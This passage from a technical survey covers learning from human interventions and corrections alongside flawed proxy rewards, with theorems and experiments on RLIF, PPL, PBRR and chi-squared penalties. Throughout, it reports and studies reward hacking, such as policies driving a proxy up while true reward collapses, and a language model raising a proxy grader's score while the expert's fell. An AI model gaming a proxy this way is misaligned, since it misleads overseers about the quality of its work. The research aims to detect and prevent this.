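Using the proxy reward to measure the cost would bring back the original problem. If an ideal driver took over after each choice behind the lorry, the proxy would give 9 for cutting in and 8.1 for waiting. AggreVaTe would then learn to cut in, even though the driver who supplied the data would have waited.

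### Experts the learner cannot match

All these bounds get worse if the learner can't represent the expert's policy. In DAgger's bound, ε_N then stays above zero no matter how many labels the expert provides.

AggreVaTe can also choose the wrong route. Ross and Bagnell describe a short, narrow road between cliffs and a longer, safe road. If the expert needs 10 minutes on the narrow road and 20 on the safe one, the recorded costs favour the narrow road because the expert drives after each tried action. If no policy available to the learner can stay on that road, the learner eventually falls off, although it could have taken the safe road successfully.

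A correction may have the same flaw, because a skilled labeller may name an action that is best only if the labeller also drives the next few seconds. The labeller shortfall κ doesn't capture this, because it is defined assuming the best possible behaviour after the action, which the learner may be unable to achieve.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove how much a learner must lose at most in this situation if it knows the probabilities of all next states. Their method picks the candidate policy whose visited states and actions are closest to the expert's. With N recorded state-action pairs, the gap to the expert is at most

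3/(1 − γ) · (distance of the closest candidate) + (a term that shrinks as 1/√N)

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities of visiting each state-action pair. If the closest candidate is at a distance of 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 0.6, and no amount of data removes it. For learners that don't know the environment, the recommendation is to practise from states that good, feasible policies can reach, as well as from the expert's states. Learning to finish a backflip from the halfway point doesn't help a humanoid robot that can never reach that point.

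### Using the moment of intervention as the reward

RLIF, the intervention method of Luo and colleagues, doesn't require the learner to imitate anyone. A safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision sets a poor example of how to handle traffic, but the need to brake indicates that something had already gone wrong.

The agent receives −1 for the step just before a human takes over and 0 for every other step. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to avoid takeovers. The algorithm also stores the human's actions as experience, but it doesn't require the agent to copy them.

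The theory builds on the threshold rule for simulated experts, in which the expert has reason to intervene if their own action beats the agent's by more than δ under Q_ref. Here Q_ref is the value of each action if a reference policy π_ref takes over afterwards. The expert intervenes with probability β when there is reason to and 1 − β otherwise. The theory requires β to be above 1/2, so interventions must be more likely after bad actions. Luo and colleagues' theorem is

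V* − V(π̃) ≤ min{ V* − V(π_ref), V* − V(π^L) } + δε/(1 − γ)

The terms are:

- **V*, V(π):** the expected discounted true reward of the best policy and of policy π. The reward per step lies between 0 and 1.
- **π̃:** a policy that maximises the intervention reward exactly.
- **π_ref and π^L:** the reference policy, by which the expert judges, and the policy by which the expert acts.
- **δ:** the threshold in the intervention rule.
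- **ε:** the share of states visited by π̃ in which it disagrees with the expert or with the reference policy, whichever share is larger.

For example, let γ = 0.9, so that values range up to 10. Suppose the expert's driving falls 4 short of the best policy, the reference policy falls 0.5 short, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The gap is then at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, so a person who drives poorly but has good judgement could train an agent that drives much better than they do.

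However, the theorem does not follow from the stated intervention rule. Suppose there is one state and the agent chooses between action A, which earns 1 at every step, and action B, which earns 0.2. The reference policy picks A, the expert picks B, and δ is 0.1. An agent that always picks B matches the expert's action, so the expert never has reason to intervene. That agent maximises the intervention reward but loses 8 of a possible 10, which exceeds the theorem's bound of 1.

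The published proof uses a stricter rule, under which the expert also has reason to intervene whenever the agent's action is more than δ worse than the *reference policy's*. Under that rule, the part of the bound that involves the reference policy holds, because a policy that never gives reason to intervene loses at most δ per step compared with the reference, and only where the two disagree. Adding up the discounted losses gives δε/(1 − γ).

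The theorem also assumes that the expert's own policy would not provoke interventions. Under the stricter rule, this assumption would keep the expert within δ/(1 − γ) of the reference, or 1 in the example, which excludes very weak experts. The part about the reference policy doesn't need this assumption, but it does need a person who steps in when the agent does worse than it should, even if that person would have made the same mistake.

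Luo and colleagues also derive a bound for DAgger, (V* − V(π^L)) + δε/(1 − γ), and conclude that RLIF is at least as good, but they compare only upper bounds. Their DAgger derivation also assumes a policy that maximises the intervention reward, whereas DAgger trains by imitation.

### What RLIF achieved

In simulation, RLIF often did far better than its experts. The table shows results for two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker2d and the one-legged Hopper. A score of 100 corresponds to a very good policy.

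| Robot | Expert's level | RLIF, judged interventions | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 110% | 108.99 | 106.51 | 53.55 | 57.94 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 99.66 | 75.62 | 44.75 | 20.49 |
| Walker2d | 20% | 102.85 | 19.11 | 11.94 | 12.37 |
| Hopper | 110% | 109.17 | 93.76 | 80.30 | 70.58 |
| Hopper | 40% | 108.42 | 103.90 | 40.66 | 38.70 |
| Hopper | 15% | 108.01 | 75.12 | 25.20 | 19.54 |

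With a 20% expert on Walker2d, the score fell from 102.85 to 19.11 when the expert intervened at random. The expert was equally weak in both cases, so the difference came from the timing of the interventions. Random interventions did less harm on Hopper, although results varied widely between runs.

Two features of the set-up helped RLIF. Its store of experience started with recordings of a good policy, 10 for Walker2d and 50 for Hopper, with all rewards set to zero. The DAgger methods trained on the same recordings. The weak experts also had excellent judgement, because their Q_ref came from the strongest policy. With a 20% expert on Walker2d, RLIF's score fell to 66.80 when Q_ref came from a 60% policy instead, and to 33.55 when it came from a 10% policy. This fits the theorem, in which the gap depends on how good the reference policy is.

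Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a real person and a robot arm that used camera images to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. The operator took over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot seemed to be doing badly. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the robot succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. In a second task, unfolding a cloth, it succeeded 95% of the time after seven rounds.

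### When people really intervene

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption about timing with eight people who supervised simulated robot arms in three tasks. Relative to the best action, the agent's actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't. People instead tended to take over after the robot had stalled or gone backwards for a while.

They then compared three rules for predicting interventions in data that they had not used to fit the rules:

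| Rule for predicting an intervention | Predictions that were right | Interventions caught |
|---|---|---|
| The current action is bad | 11% | 45% |
| Recent progress is too small | 18% | 61% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |

The rule based on the current action beats chance, but not by enough to justify a theorem that treats it as exact. The progress rule is better, although most of its predictions are wrong too. The study describes the participants' task as watching for insufficient progress, and if they were told this, the progress rule may have had an advantage.

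This matters for RLIF because the step before a takeover may not contain the mistake. Reinforcement learning can pass the penalty back to earlier steps, so RLIF may still work. But the theorem no longer applies, because whether an action in a given state leads to a takeover can depend on what came before. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within 8,000 steps on one and 12,000 on the other.

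Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how often each participant's action was better than the robot's, and the estimates ranged from 52% to 70%. So even the weaker assumption, that a correction improves on the action it replaces without necessarily being the best one, was often false. Participants made these corrections by taking over live with a 3D mouse, and someone who names an action afterwards might do better.

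The learner also does worse when the human reacts late. An expert who intervenes just before a crash shows the learner how to escape danger but not how to avoid it. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, trained HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from simulated experts whose delays in intervening varied. On a humanoid robot, the average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

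Zhu and colleagues then modelled a person who steps in when the errors over a recent window add up to more than a tolerance α. Suppose the person intervenes after one segment at α = 2 and leaves another alone at α = 1. The first segment's total error must be above 2 and the second's at most 1, which shows that the first was worse but not which action was to blame. Their method learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons. They tested it in a driving simulator with human supervisors, who graded their own delays on a four-point scale. The trained agent crashed or left the road in 34% of highway drives, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. At a busy intersection, it completed the task no more often than HG-DAgger.

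Corrections made after the run avoid the reaction delay, because the labeller can go back to where the trouble started. Their timing can still be inconsistent, as it was when operators reviewed videos of robot failures.

### Spreading a correction to other states

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (PPL; Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses each intervention to train the agent in states it has not reached yet. PPL predicts where the agent would go if it repeated its action and shows the human that path. If the human steps in, PPL assumes that the human's action would also be better than the agent's in the next L predicted states.

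Their theorem bounds the value the agent loses relative to the human by a constant times

√(ε_opt + δ_pref) + δ_dist

Here ε_opt measures how well training fits the preferences, and δ_pref measures how often those preferences are wrong in the predicted states. δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the agent visits. A larger L reduces δ_dist because it covers more of the agent's path, but it increases δ_pref because the human's action is less likely to be right further ahead. In a driving simulator, L = 4 worked best. With a human supervisor, PPL reached a success rate of 76% after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for PVP. The human drove for 2,900 steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP.

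Sparse corrections cover too few states, which the theorem captures in δ_dist. This term stays large when only a few selected states are labelled, and copying those labels to other states helps only where they are still correct. The theorem also measures the learner's success against the human, so it gives no protection from the human's bad habits.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, by the same researchers (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), lets the agent decide when to ask for help. The agent learns a score that is high for actions that differ clearly from the human's, and it asks when the score passes a threshold. People no longer have to watch constantly, but because the agent picks the states, their choice no longer shows which mistakes a person considered serious.

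### What a labeller's choice of state reveals

An imitation loss also discards the information in the human's choice of which state to correct. ICoPro's margin loss is the same whether the labeller marked a state as the worst mistake in a segment or picked it at random. RLIF's results with weak experts suggest that this choice can be more informative than the corrective action.

A learner could give a reward of −1 to each action the labeller rejects. A rejected action has a recorded next state, unlike the preferred action. But the labeller must be free to leave a segment unmarked. If they had to mark one state in every segment, each segment would bring exactly one penalty however well the agent drove, so the number of penalties wouldn't change as the agent improved.

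Unmarked segments could support a guarantee. Suppose a labeller leaves a segment unmarked only if no action in it is more than δ worse than the reference policy's action. If 300 randomly chosen segments from a finished policy are all unmarked, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its segments contain an action that falls short by more than δ. In the remaining segments, the policy loses at most δ per step compared with the reference.

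## When do a few human labels make a flawed reward safe to use?

A proxy reward can guide the agent in the many states that no labeller reviews, but it is safe to follow only if its errors are limited in some way. Labels alone don't limit these errors, because if the proxy and the labeller can both be arbitrary, the same data can fit two opposite true rewards. Researchers have proved results under several such limits, mostly for methods that use preferences or written comments instead of corrective actions.

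### A proxy that is close everywhere

Suppose the proxy is never off by more than η, whatever the state and action. Over an endless run the discounted errors add up to at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), so every policy's value under the proxy is within η/(1 − γ) of its true value. Let J̃ be the value under the proxy and π̃ the policy that maximises it. Then

J(π̃) ≥ J̃(π̃) − η/(1 − γ) ≥ J̃(π*) − η/(1 − γ) ≥ J(π*) − 2η/(1 − γ)

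The first and last steps each replace one reward with the other, which changes the value by at most η/(1 − γ). The middle step holds because no policy has a higher value than π̃ under the proxy. The suboptimality gap is therefore at most 2η/(1 − γ).

At η = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.1/0.01 = 10. With rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible discounted total is 100, so the agent might lose up to a tenth of it. If a crash reduces the reward by 1, that loss is equivalent to one extra crash every ten steps.

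The bound can't be improved, because some cases reach it. Suppose one road gives a true reward of 0.55 at every step and another gives 0.45, while the proxy gives 0.5 on both. The proxy is off by only 0.05, but an agent that maximises it may take either road. If it takes the worse one, it loses 0.1 per step, or 10 in total.

The bigger problem is that η is a maximum, so a single bad entry determines it. In the lorry example, the one missing penalty makes η = 2, so at γ = 0.9 the bound is 40, while the actual loss is 1.1. In the comments on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one reader calls the bound "horrible". Another, John Wentworth, argues that real proxies fail because they stop approximating the goal at all once behaviour changes. When the British paid for dead snakes, for example, the payments were a reasonable measure of snake control until people started farming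 snakes.

Corrections show where the proxy causes the agent to make mistakes, so they might allow a bound to leave out the worst entries, even though they don't measure η.

### A proxy that is right about familiar behaviour

Another approach limits how far training moves the agent. It uses a policy's *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time the policy spends on each state-action pair. A policy's value is proportional to the average reward under this measure. Policies therefore form a many-sided solid in which each reward is a direction, and training on the proxy moves the agent in the proxy's direction.

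If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The method in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* assumes a known limit on the angle and stops training as soon as the next move might lower some reward function within that limit of the proxy. This provably avoids the decline but can give up a lot of reward. The angle also gives equal weight to all state-action pairs, including those that no sensible policy would visit.

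Laidlaw and colleagues instead weight the pairs by how often a base policy π_0 visits them. Their theorem combines two quantities. One is the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward over the base policy's visits. The other is the *chi-squared divergence*, which measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure μ has moved from the base policy's μ_0:

χ² = sum over all (s, a) of μ(s, a)²/μ_0(s, a) − 1

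It is 0 if the two measures are the same, and infinite if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. Suppose the base drivers spend 1% of their discounted time on some risky manoeuvre. The table shows what happens as a new policy uses the manoeuvre more and keeps the rest of its behaviour in the same proportions. For comparison, the table includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which developers commonly use to train language models.

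| New policy's share | χ² divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 24.3 | 1.6 |

Let J now stand for the average reward per discounted step. The theorem is

[J(π) − J(π_0)]/sd(r*) ≥ (1/ρ) · { [J̃(π) − J̃(π_0)]/sd(r̃) − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) }

Suppose we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their means under the base policy. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise the proxy by increasing this remainder. But a policy whose chi-squared divergence from the base policy is χ² can shift the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations, so the remainder can add at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) to the average proxy reward. Any further increase must come from the true reward.

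For example, if ρ = 0.8 and a policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations at χ² = 1, the true reward rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.1 but also raises χ² to 4, the bound falls to (1.1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty of sd(r̃) · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ².

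Penalties were tested in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy alone made the true reward much worse. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose values in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | χ² penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
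| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

These figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which designers couldn't identify in practice. In the pandemic test, the agent achieved only a small part of the possible improvement because it stayed close to a mediocre base policy. The theorem lets designers confirm an improvement if they know ρ, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be one.

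ICoPro has no comparable safeguard. Its pseudo-labels keep the agent's actions close to those of an earlier copy, but Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can give a bound like theirs. In the insulin task, a policy that was only slightly more likely to give a little less insulin produced glucose levels far outside the healthy range. ICoPro also compares the agent with a newer copy in each cycle, so many small changes can add up to a large one.

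Corrective actions could help build the base policy. If an agent first learned to imitate the labeller, the theorem would limit how much the proxy could then spoil its behaviour. But corrections aren't enough to estimate ρ. Someone would have to rate a random sample of the base policy's steps, whereas a correction only ranks two actions in a state the labeller picked.

### A proxy that groups situations correctly

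A proxy can be wrong about what to do and still save human effort if it distinguishes the right situations. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, illustrate this with a student doctor, who supplies plenty of data, and an experienced doctor, who supplies very little. They treat each doctor as a policy that maps a patient's question to a distribution over answers. The student's data provably reduce the amount of expert data needed if four conditions hold:

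- **Same groups:** the expert gives two patients the same advice exactly when the student gives both of them the same advice, even if the student's advice is wrong.
- **Same repertoire:** any advice the expert gives to one patient is advice that the student gives to some patient.
- **Simple description:** a small number D of coordinates is enough to identify each distribution over answers in the student's repertoire.
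- **No sudden jumps:** if the student treats two patients almost alike, the expert doesn't treat them very differently.

Under these conditions, the expert's policy consists of the same parts as the student's plus a small *adapter*, which changes the advice each group of patients receives. If the student blames every morning headache on stress but the expert orders a blood test, a few expert judgements can correct the advice for the whole group. The learner trains the shared parts on the student's data, then freezes them and trains the adapter on the expert's data.

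The benefit depends on how much simpler the adapter is than the full problem. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the amount of expert data sufficient to guarantee an error of ε grows as (1/ε)^(D+2). Without the student's data, the exponent is D′ + 2, where D′ is the number of coordinates in a general-purpose representation of the question. If D = 2 and D′ = 10, halving the error multiplies the sufficient amount by 16 with the student's data and by about 4,000 without them. A learner may need less than these amounts in either case, and the comparison assumes that the student's data have identified the shared parts exactly.

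On a poster about this work, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues give an example that meets the conditions. The proxy divides the expert's log-probabilities by 5 and converts the results back into probabilities. If the expert gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the proxy gives them about 49%, 31% and 20%. The proxy's probabilities are much closer together, but they preserve every distinction the expert makes.

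The proxy in the lorry example loses a distinction that the labeller makes. An agent that maximises the proxy cuts in whether the car in the left lane is close behind or far away, because both manoeuvres earn the same proxy reward. The labeller would cut in only if the car were far away. The proxy policy puts both situations in the same group, so no adapter can separate them. If the proxy had accounted for the other car but given it too little weight, a few labels might have been enough.

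Zhu, de Souza and colleagues judge their conditions by what the two sources know. Student doctors can recognise which symptoms matter, whereas crowd workers without medical training probably can't. Designers could also test the conditions directly:

1. To test the groups, find pairs of states that the proxy policy treats alike and ask the labeller about both. If 100 random pairs produce no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such pairs violate the condition in that direction.
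2. To test the repertoire, check whether the proxy policy ever takes each action that the labeller names.
3. To test the number of coordinates, fit the model with a small D and measure its error on proxy data that it hasn't seen.
4. To look for jumps, compare the labeller's choices in states where the proxy's choices are nearly the same. This can reveal a jump but can't rule one out elsewhere.

Corrective actions suit these tests better than preferences, because they show directly what the labeller would do. The designers would still have to choose which states to ask about, and ask more than once in each state if the labeller is inconsistent. The theorem covers only single questions and answers, so it doesn't account for how one action leads to the next state. It also treats the expert's policy as the target, so any bad habits of the labeller would remain.

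### Repairing the reward itself

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, starts from the proxy and learns an additive correction g from comparisons between complete runs. The repaired reward is r̃ + g, and g is a neural network. The loss has three parts:

(preference loss for r̃ + g)
+ λ₁ · average of [ g(run 1)² + g(run 2)² ] over pairs that the proxy ranks correctly
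+ λ₂ · average of g(preferred run)² over pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly

Here g(run) is the total discounted correction over a run. The preference loss trains the repaired reward to match people's choices, and the λ₁ term penalizes changes where the proxy already matches those choices.

In the lorry example, the proxy gives the cut-in a value of 9 and waiting a value of 8.1, but people prefer to wait. To match that preference, the learner could raise the value of waiting or lower the value of the cut-in. The λ₂ part of the loss penalises changes to the value of the preferred run, so the learner mostly lowers the value of the cut-in. This suits proxies that give too much reward to bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual kind of error. Both penalties fade over the rounds in case a proxy has other kinds of error.

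Waiting is better by 1.1 under the true reward, so in the standard preference model people choose it 75% of the time. To match that rate, the learner has to lower the cut-in's score from 9 to 7, which adds the missing penalty of 2.

PBRR searches for reward errors that the agent is likely to exploit. In each round, it trains a policy on the current repaired reward and collects human comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, such as a simple hand-written controller. The version with a regret bound also tracks which policies could still be optimal given the data. It uses another pair of these candidates if comparing them would be much more informative than comparing the trained policy with the reference.

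*Regret* is the total value the learner loses over T rounds compared with the best policy. With high probability, the regret of this version grows at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so the bound on the average loss per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. The bound also grows with the number of features that determine a run's return. An earlier method without a proxy has a slightly tighter bound. The theorem therefore shows that starting from a flawed reward does little harm, but it doesn't show that doing so reduces the number of labels needed.

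The evidence that PBRR needs fewer labels comes from experiments on four of the tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues used, excluding the chatbot. Within two rounds of repair, PBRR clearly outperformed every alternative on all the tasks except traffic control, where it matched a method that learned its reward from scratch. It also outperformed the reference policy on every task. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since PBRR matched or beat the alternatives even when the reference was a randomly initialised network. The experiments simulated all the preferences from the true reward and averaged each result over only three runs.

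The experiments always compared the trained policy with the reference, so the regret bound doesn't apply to them. A weaker theorem covers this version and shows that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference. Roughly, if the reference were better, people would have preferred its runs, and a reward that fits those preferences would have led to a different policy. The proof assumes noiseless preferences between every pair of runs, and that people judge a run by how much each action loses compared with the best one available.

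Repair could work in a case where ICoPro's margin loss failed. In the earlier example with states s0 and s1, the margin loss kept the value of s1 too high, so the agent never stopped in s0 as it should have. Lowering the proxy reward for a from 2 to 0.8 or less would fix this, as treating the label as binding did.

The learner could repair a reward from corrective actions by requiring the marked action's Q-value under r̃ + g to be at least as high as the rejected action's. A correction identifies the step that needs repair, unlike a comparison of whole runs. However, a consistent labeller's corrections give only a lower limit on the size of the repair. For the cut-in, that limit is 0.9, while the full repair is 2. The learner would also have to find out what follows the marked action, for instance by resetting a simulator to the labelled state.

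### The cost of persistent errors in the labels

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves how much regret a learner must incur when its human feedback is also flawed. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's run with a reference run. Each source prefers the learner's run with a probability that may differ from an ideal judge's, but these differences add up to at most ω over all the episodes. Regret here is how far the learner's chance of winning the ideal judge's comparisons falls short of the best policy's, summed over the episodes.

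For any algorithm, there is a problem on which the expected regret is at least of the order of

max{ √(K/M), ω }

apart from logarithmic factors and up to a maximum of K. The √(K/M) part comes from random noise, so more sources reduce it. The ω part comes from persistent errors, and more sources don't help.

For example, with 10,000 episodes and 4 sources, √(K/M) is 50. If every source can be off by 5 percentage points in each episode, ω is 500. Using 100 sources would reduce the noise part to 10 but leave ω at 500. If the 5-point error persists, ω grows in proportion to K, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per episode will approach zero.

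Shi and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is at most of order √(K/M) + ω. It gives less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are still very uncertain, because errors there do the most damage. A standard algorithm that treats all labels as unbiased can have regret of order ω√K. With ω = 10 in the example, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 60 for Shi and colleagues' algorithm, while the standard algorithm's regret can reach 1,000.

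A proxy reward can be one of the sources and the human another. In the lorry example, under the same preference model, the proxy's figures imply a 71% chance of preferring the cut-in, but the true figures imply 25%. Every such comparison would use up 0.46 of the budget ω. Because the same ω has to cover every source, the least accurate one determines the bound. The theorem therefore gives no better guarantee when the human is right wherever the proxy is wrong, which is the case Jiang and colleagues hoped for.

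The proof concerns comparisons, so the exact bound doesn't apply to corrective actions. A label that picks one of 18 actions can contain more information than a yes-or-no answer, which might reduce the loss from noise. The loss from persistent errors should remain in some form, because more labels don't remove a labeller's consistent bias.

### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward don't need repair. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and are the usual way to train language models by reinforcement. In their simplest case, each output has a score that determines its probability. During training, the score changes at the rate

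(current probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward)

Two kinds of error are therefore usually harmless. If a bad output gets the wrong reward but still scores below the initial average reward, its probability tends to fall anyway. If an output is very unlikely at the start, its reward has almost no influence for a long time.

An error in the proxy reward can even speed up learning. Suppose the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. At the start, the policy produces the best output 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, so the average reward is about −0.82. The best output's score rises at a rate of 0.001 × 1.82 and the mediocre one's at 0.1 × 1.62, which is 89 times as fast. The policy soon produces almost nothing but the mediocre output and then learns extremely slowly. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, that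 output's score no longer rises and the policy moves towards the best one instead.

Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved has no upper limit as the best output's initial probability p approaches zero. With the correct reward, the time needed grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13), and with the error it grows at most as fast as 1/p. The ratio of these bounds grows slowly, though, and is only about 3 when p is one in a million, ignoring constants. The proof also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler model than a neural network.

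Shang and colleagues' experiments with language models support the main idea. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints in the same response. When one constraint was much easier at the start, a reward of 0.5 for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while a reward only for satisfying both could teach it both. The theory was less successful at predicting which learned reward would work best. They adjusted the standard accuracy measure to ignore errors that should be harmless. The adjusted measure usually predicted better across 13 reward models, but its correlation with the actual benefit stayed below 0.4.

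These results don't apply to ICoPro, because its Bellman updates can spread the value of an overrated action even if the agent has rarely tried it.

Corrective actions might also make helpful errors unnecessary. When a policy learns to imitate a labelled action, the usual loss raises that action's score at a rate of 1 minus its current probability. For the best output in the example, that rate is 0.999, about 550 times the rate from the correct reward. Labels therefore have the most effect on good actions that the agent rarely tries.

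### Updating the proxy during training

A proxy that starts out sound can fail as the agent changes, so designers could update it with fresh human judgements collected during training. Ye and Benton tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) on two tasks that are hard to grade automatically. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert and gave each output a written review and a score out of 100. The proxy was a copy of the weaker model that learned to grade like the expert.

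They first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which required very many reviews. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that improvement other methods achieved and how many fewer expert reviews they used.

| How the proxy learned | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer reviews | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
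| Fine-tuning on the expert's reviews | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

New instructions helped with stories, mostly in the first round, but for plans they did no better than the original proxy. Fine-tuning worked much better, but even the smallest run for stories started with 3,000 reviews and added 1,500 in every round. By comparison, the people who trained ICoPro agents gave fewer than 500 labels per task.

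The expert's written reviews were important. A proxy trained only on the expert's scores failed within 200 training steps in every round, as the model learned to raise the proxy's score while the expert's fell. When Ye and Benton trained a proxy only on the written reviews, it did as well as one trained on both reviews and scores.

Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's scores for the model's current outputs. It fell as training continued, and in some later rounds the expert's score dropped even though the correlation was still positive. This is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, in which a positive correlation is not enough to guarantee improvement if the policy moves too far. Measuring the correlation accurately took about 1,000 expert reviews. They tested only two tasks, ran each method once or twice, and used a simulated expert that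 simplifies real human judgement.

ICoPro also collects new labels on the current policy's behavior in every cycle, but it never changes the proxy reward, so the same errors conflict with the labels throughout training. A version that updated the reward would have to learn it from corrective actions, which include neither a score nor a reason. It is unclear whether that reward would be as fragile as the one trained on scores alone.

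The check that Ye and Benton used with their grading instructions would be easier to adapt. Every 50 training steps, they collected 100 new expert reviews and stopped to update the proxy if the expert's score had clearly fallen. They did this because they found it hard to undo the damage once the model had learned to exploit the proxy. With corrective actions, the labeller could review a random sample of segments at each check and leave the acceptable ones unmarked. If the share of unmarked segments fell while the proxy reward kept rising, the designers would have a reason to stop.

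## What has been proved when expert examples are added to policy iteration?

Some older theorems cover a setting close to ICoPro's, in which a learner combines rewards with examples of the right action in multi-step tasks. They concern *policy iteration*, an alternative to repeated Bellman updates. They assume that the reward is correct, but part of one theorem still holds when it isn't.

### Policy iteration

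Policy iteration alternates between two steps. The learner first estimates the Q-value of each action in each state, which is the value of taking that action and then following the current policy. It then switches to the policy that takes the action with the highest estimate in every state.

In the lorry example, suppose the agent knows the true reward and starts with a policy of staying behind the lorry for ever. At γ = 0.9, the rounds go as follows:

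| Round | Policy to evaluate | Cut in | Wait | Move over once the lane is clear | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay behind the lorry | 7 | 0 | 9 | Cut in, or move over if the lane is clear |
| 2 | Cut in, or move over if the lane is clear | 7 | 8.1 | 9 | Wait, then move over |
| 3 | Wait, then move over | 7 | 8.1 | 9 | No change |

Waiting looks worthless in the first round because the starting policy never leaves the lorry. Once the agent has learned to move over, waiting is worth more than cutting in. Under the proxy reward, cutting in would be worth 9 in every round, and the agent would never switch to waiting.

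When policy iteration uses exact values, each new policy is at least as good as the last. Approximate policy iteration uses estimates, and an error can make the new policy worse. Lazaric, Ghavamzadeh and Munos (2016), in *Analysis of Classification-based Policy Iteration Algorithms*, point out that the learner may then switch back and forth between policies forever. The theory can still guarantee that the policies' losses stay below a bound, even if the policies never converge.

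A classic bound on the long-run loss is 2γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest error in the estimated values. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 180, so errors of 0.01 could cause a loss of up to 1.8. Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, replaced the largest error with an average over states. They also proved that an error's effect fades exponentially over later iterations, so it makes sense to save most of the data for the last ones.

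### APID adds the expert to the value estimate

Kim, Farahmand and colleagues, in *Learning from Limited Demonstrations*, changed the estimation step. For the current policy π, their method APID looks for the Q-function that minimises

average of [ Q(s, a) − (T^π Q)(s, a) ]² + λ · J(Q)² + α · average of max{ 0, 1 − [ Q(s, a^E) − max over a ≠ a^E of Q(s, a) ] }

Here T^π is the Bellman operator for a fixed policy, which uses π's next action instead of the best one. J(Q) measures how complicated the Q-function is, and λ sets the penalty for complexity. The last part is ICoPro's margin loss with C = 1, where a^E is the expert's action. α controls how much the expert's examples count, so the learner ignores them when α = 0 and mostly imitates them when α is very large.

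Kim and colleagues wanted the expert's examples to shape the values in the few states where they exist, and the reward data to improve the policy everywhere else. But Chemali and Lazaric (2015), in *Direct Policy Iteration with Demonstrations*, point out that the two aims can conflict. In round 1 of the lorry example, the reward and the expert are both right. The expert says "wait", but the correct values for the current policy are 0 for waiting and 7 for cutting in. The margin term requires waiting to lead by 1, so the exact value function violates it by 8.

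### What APID's theorem guarantees

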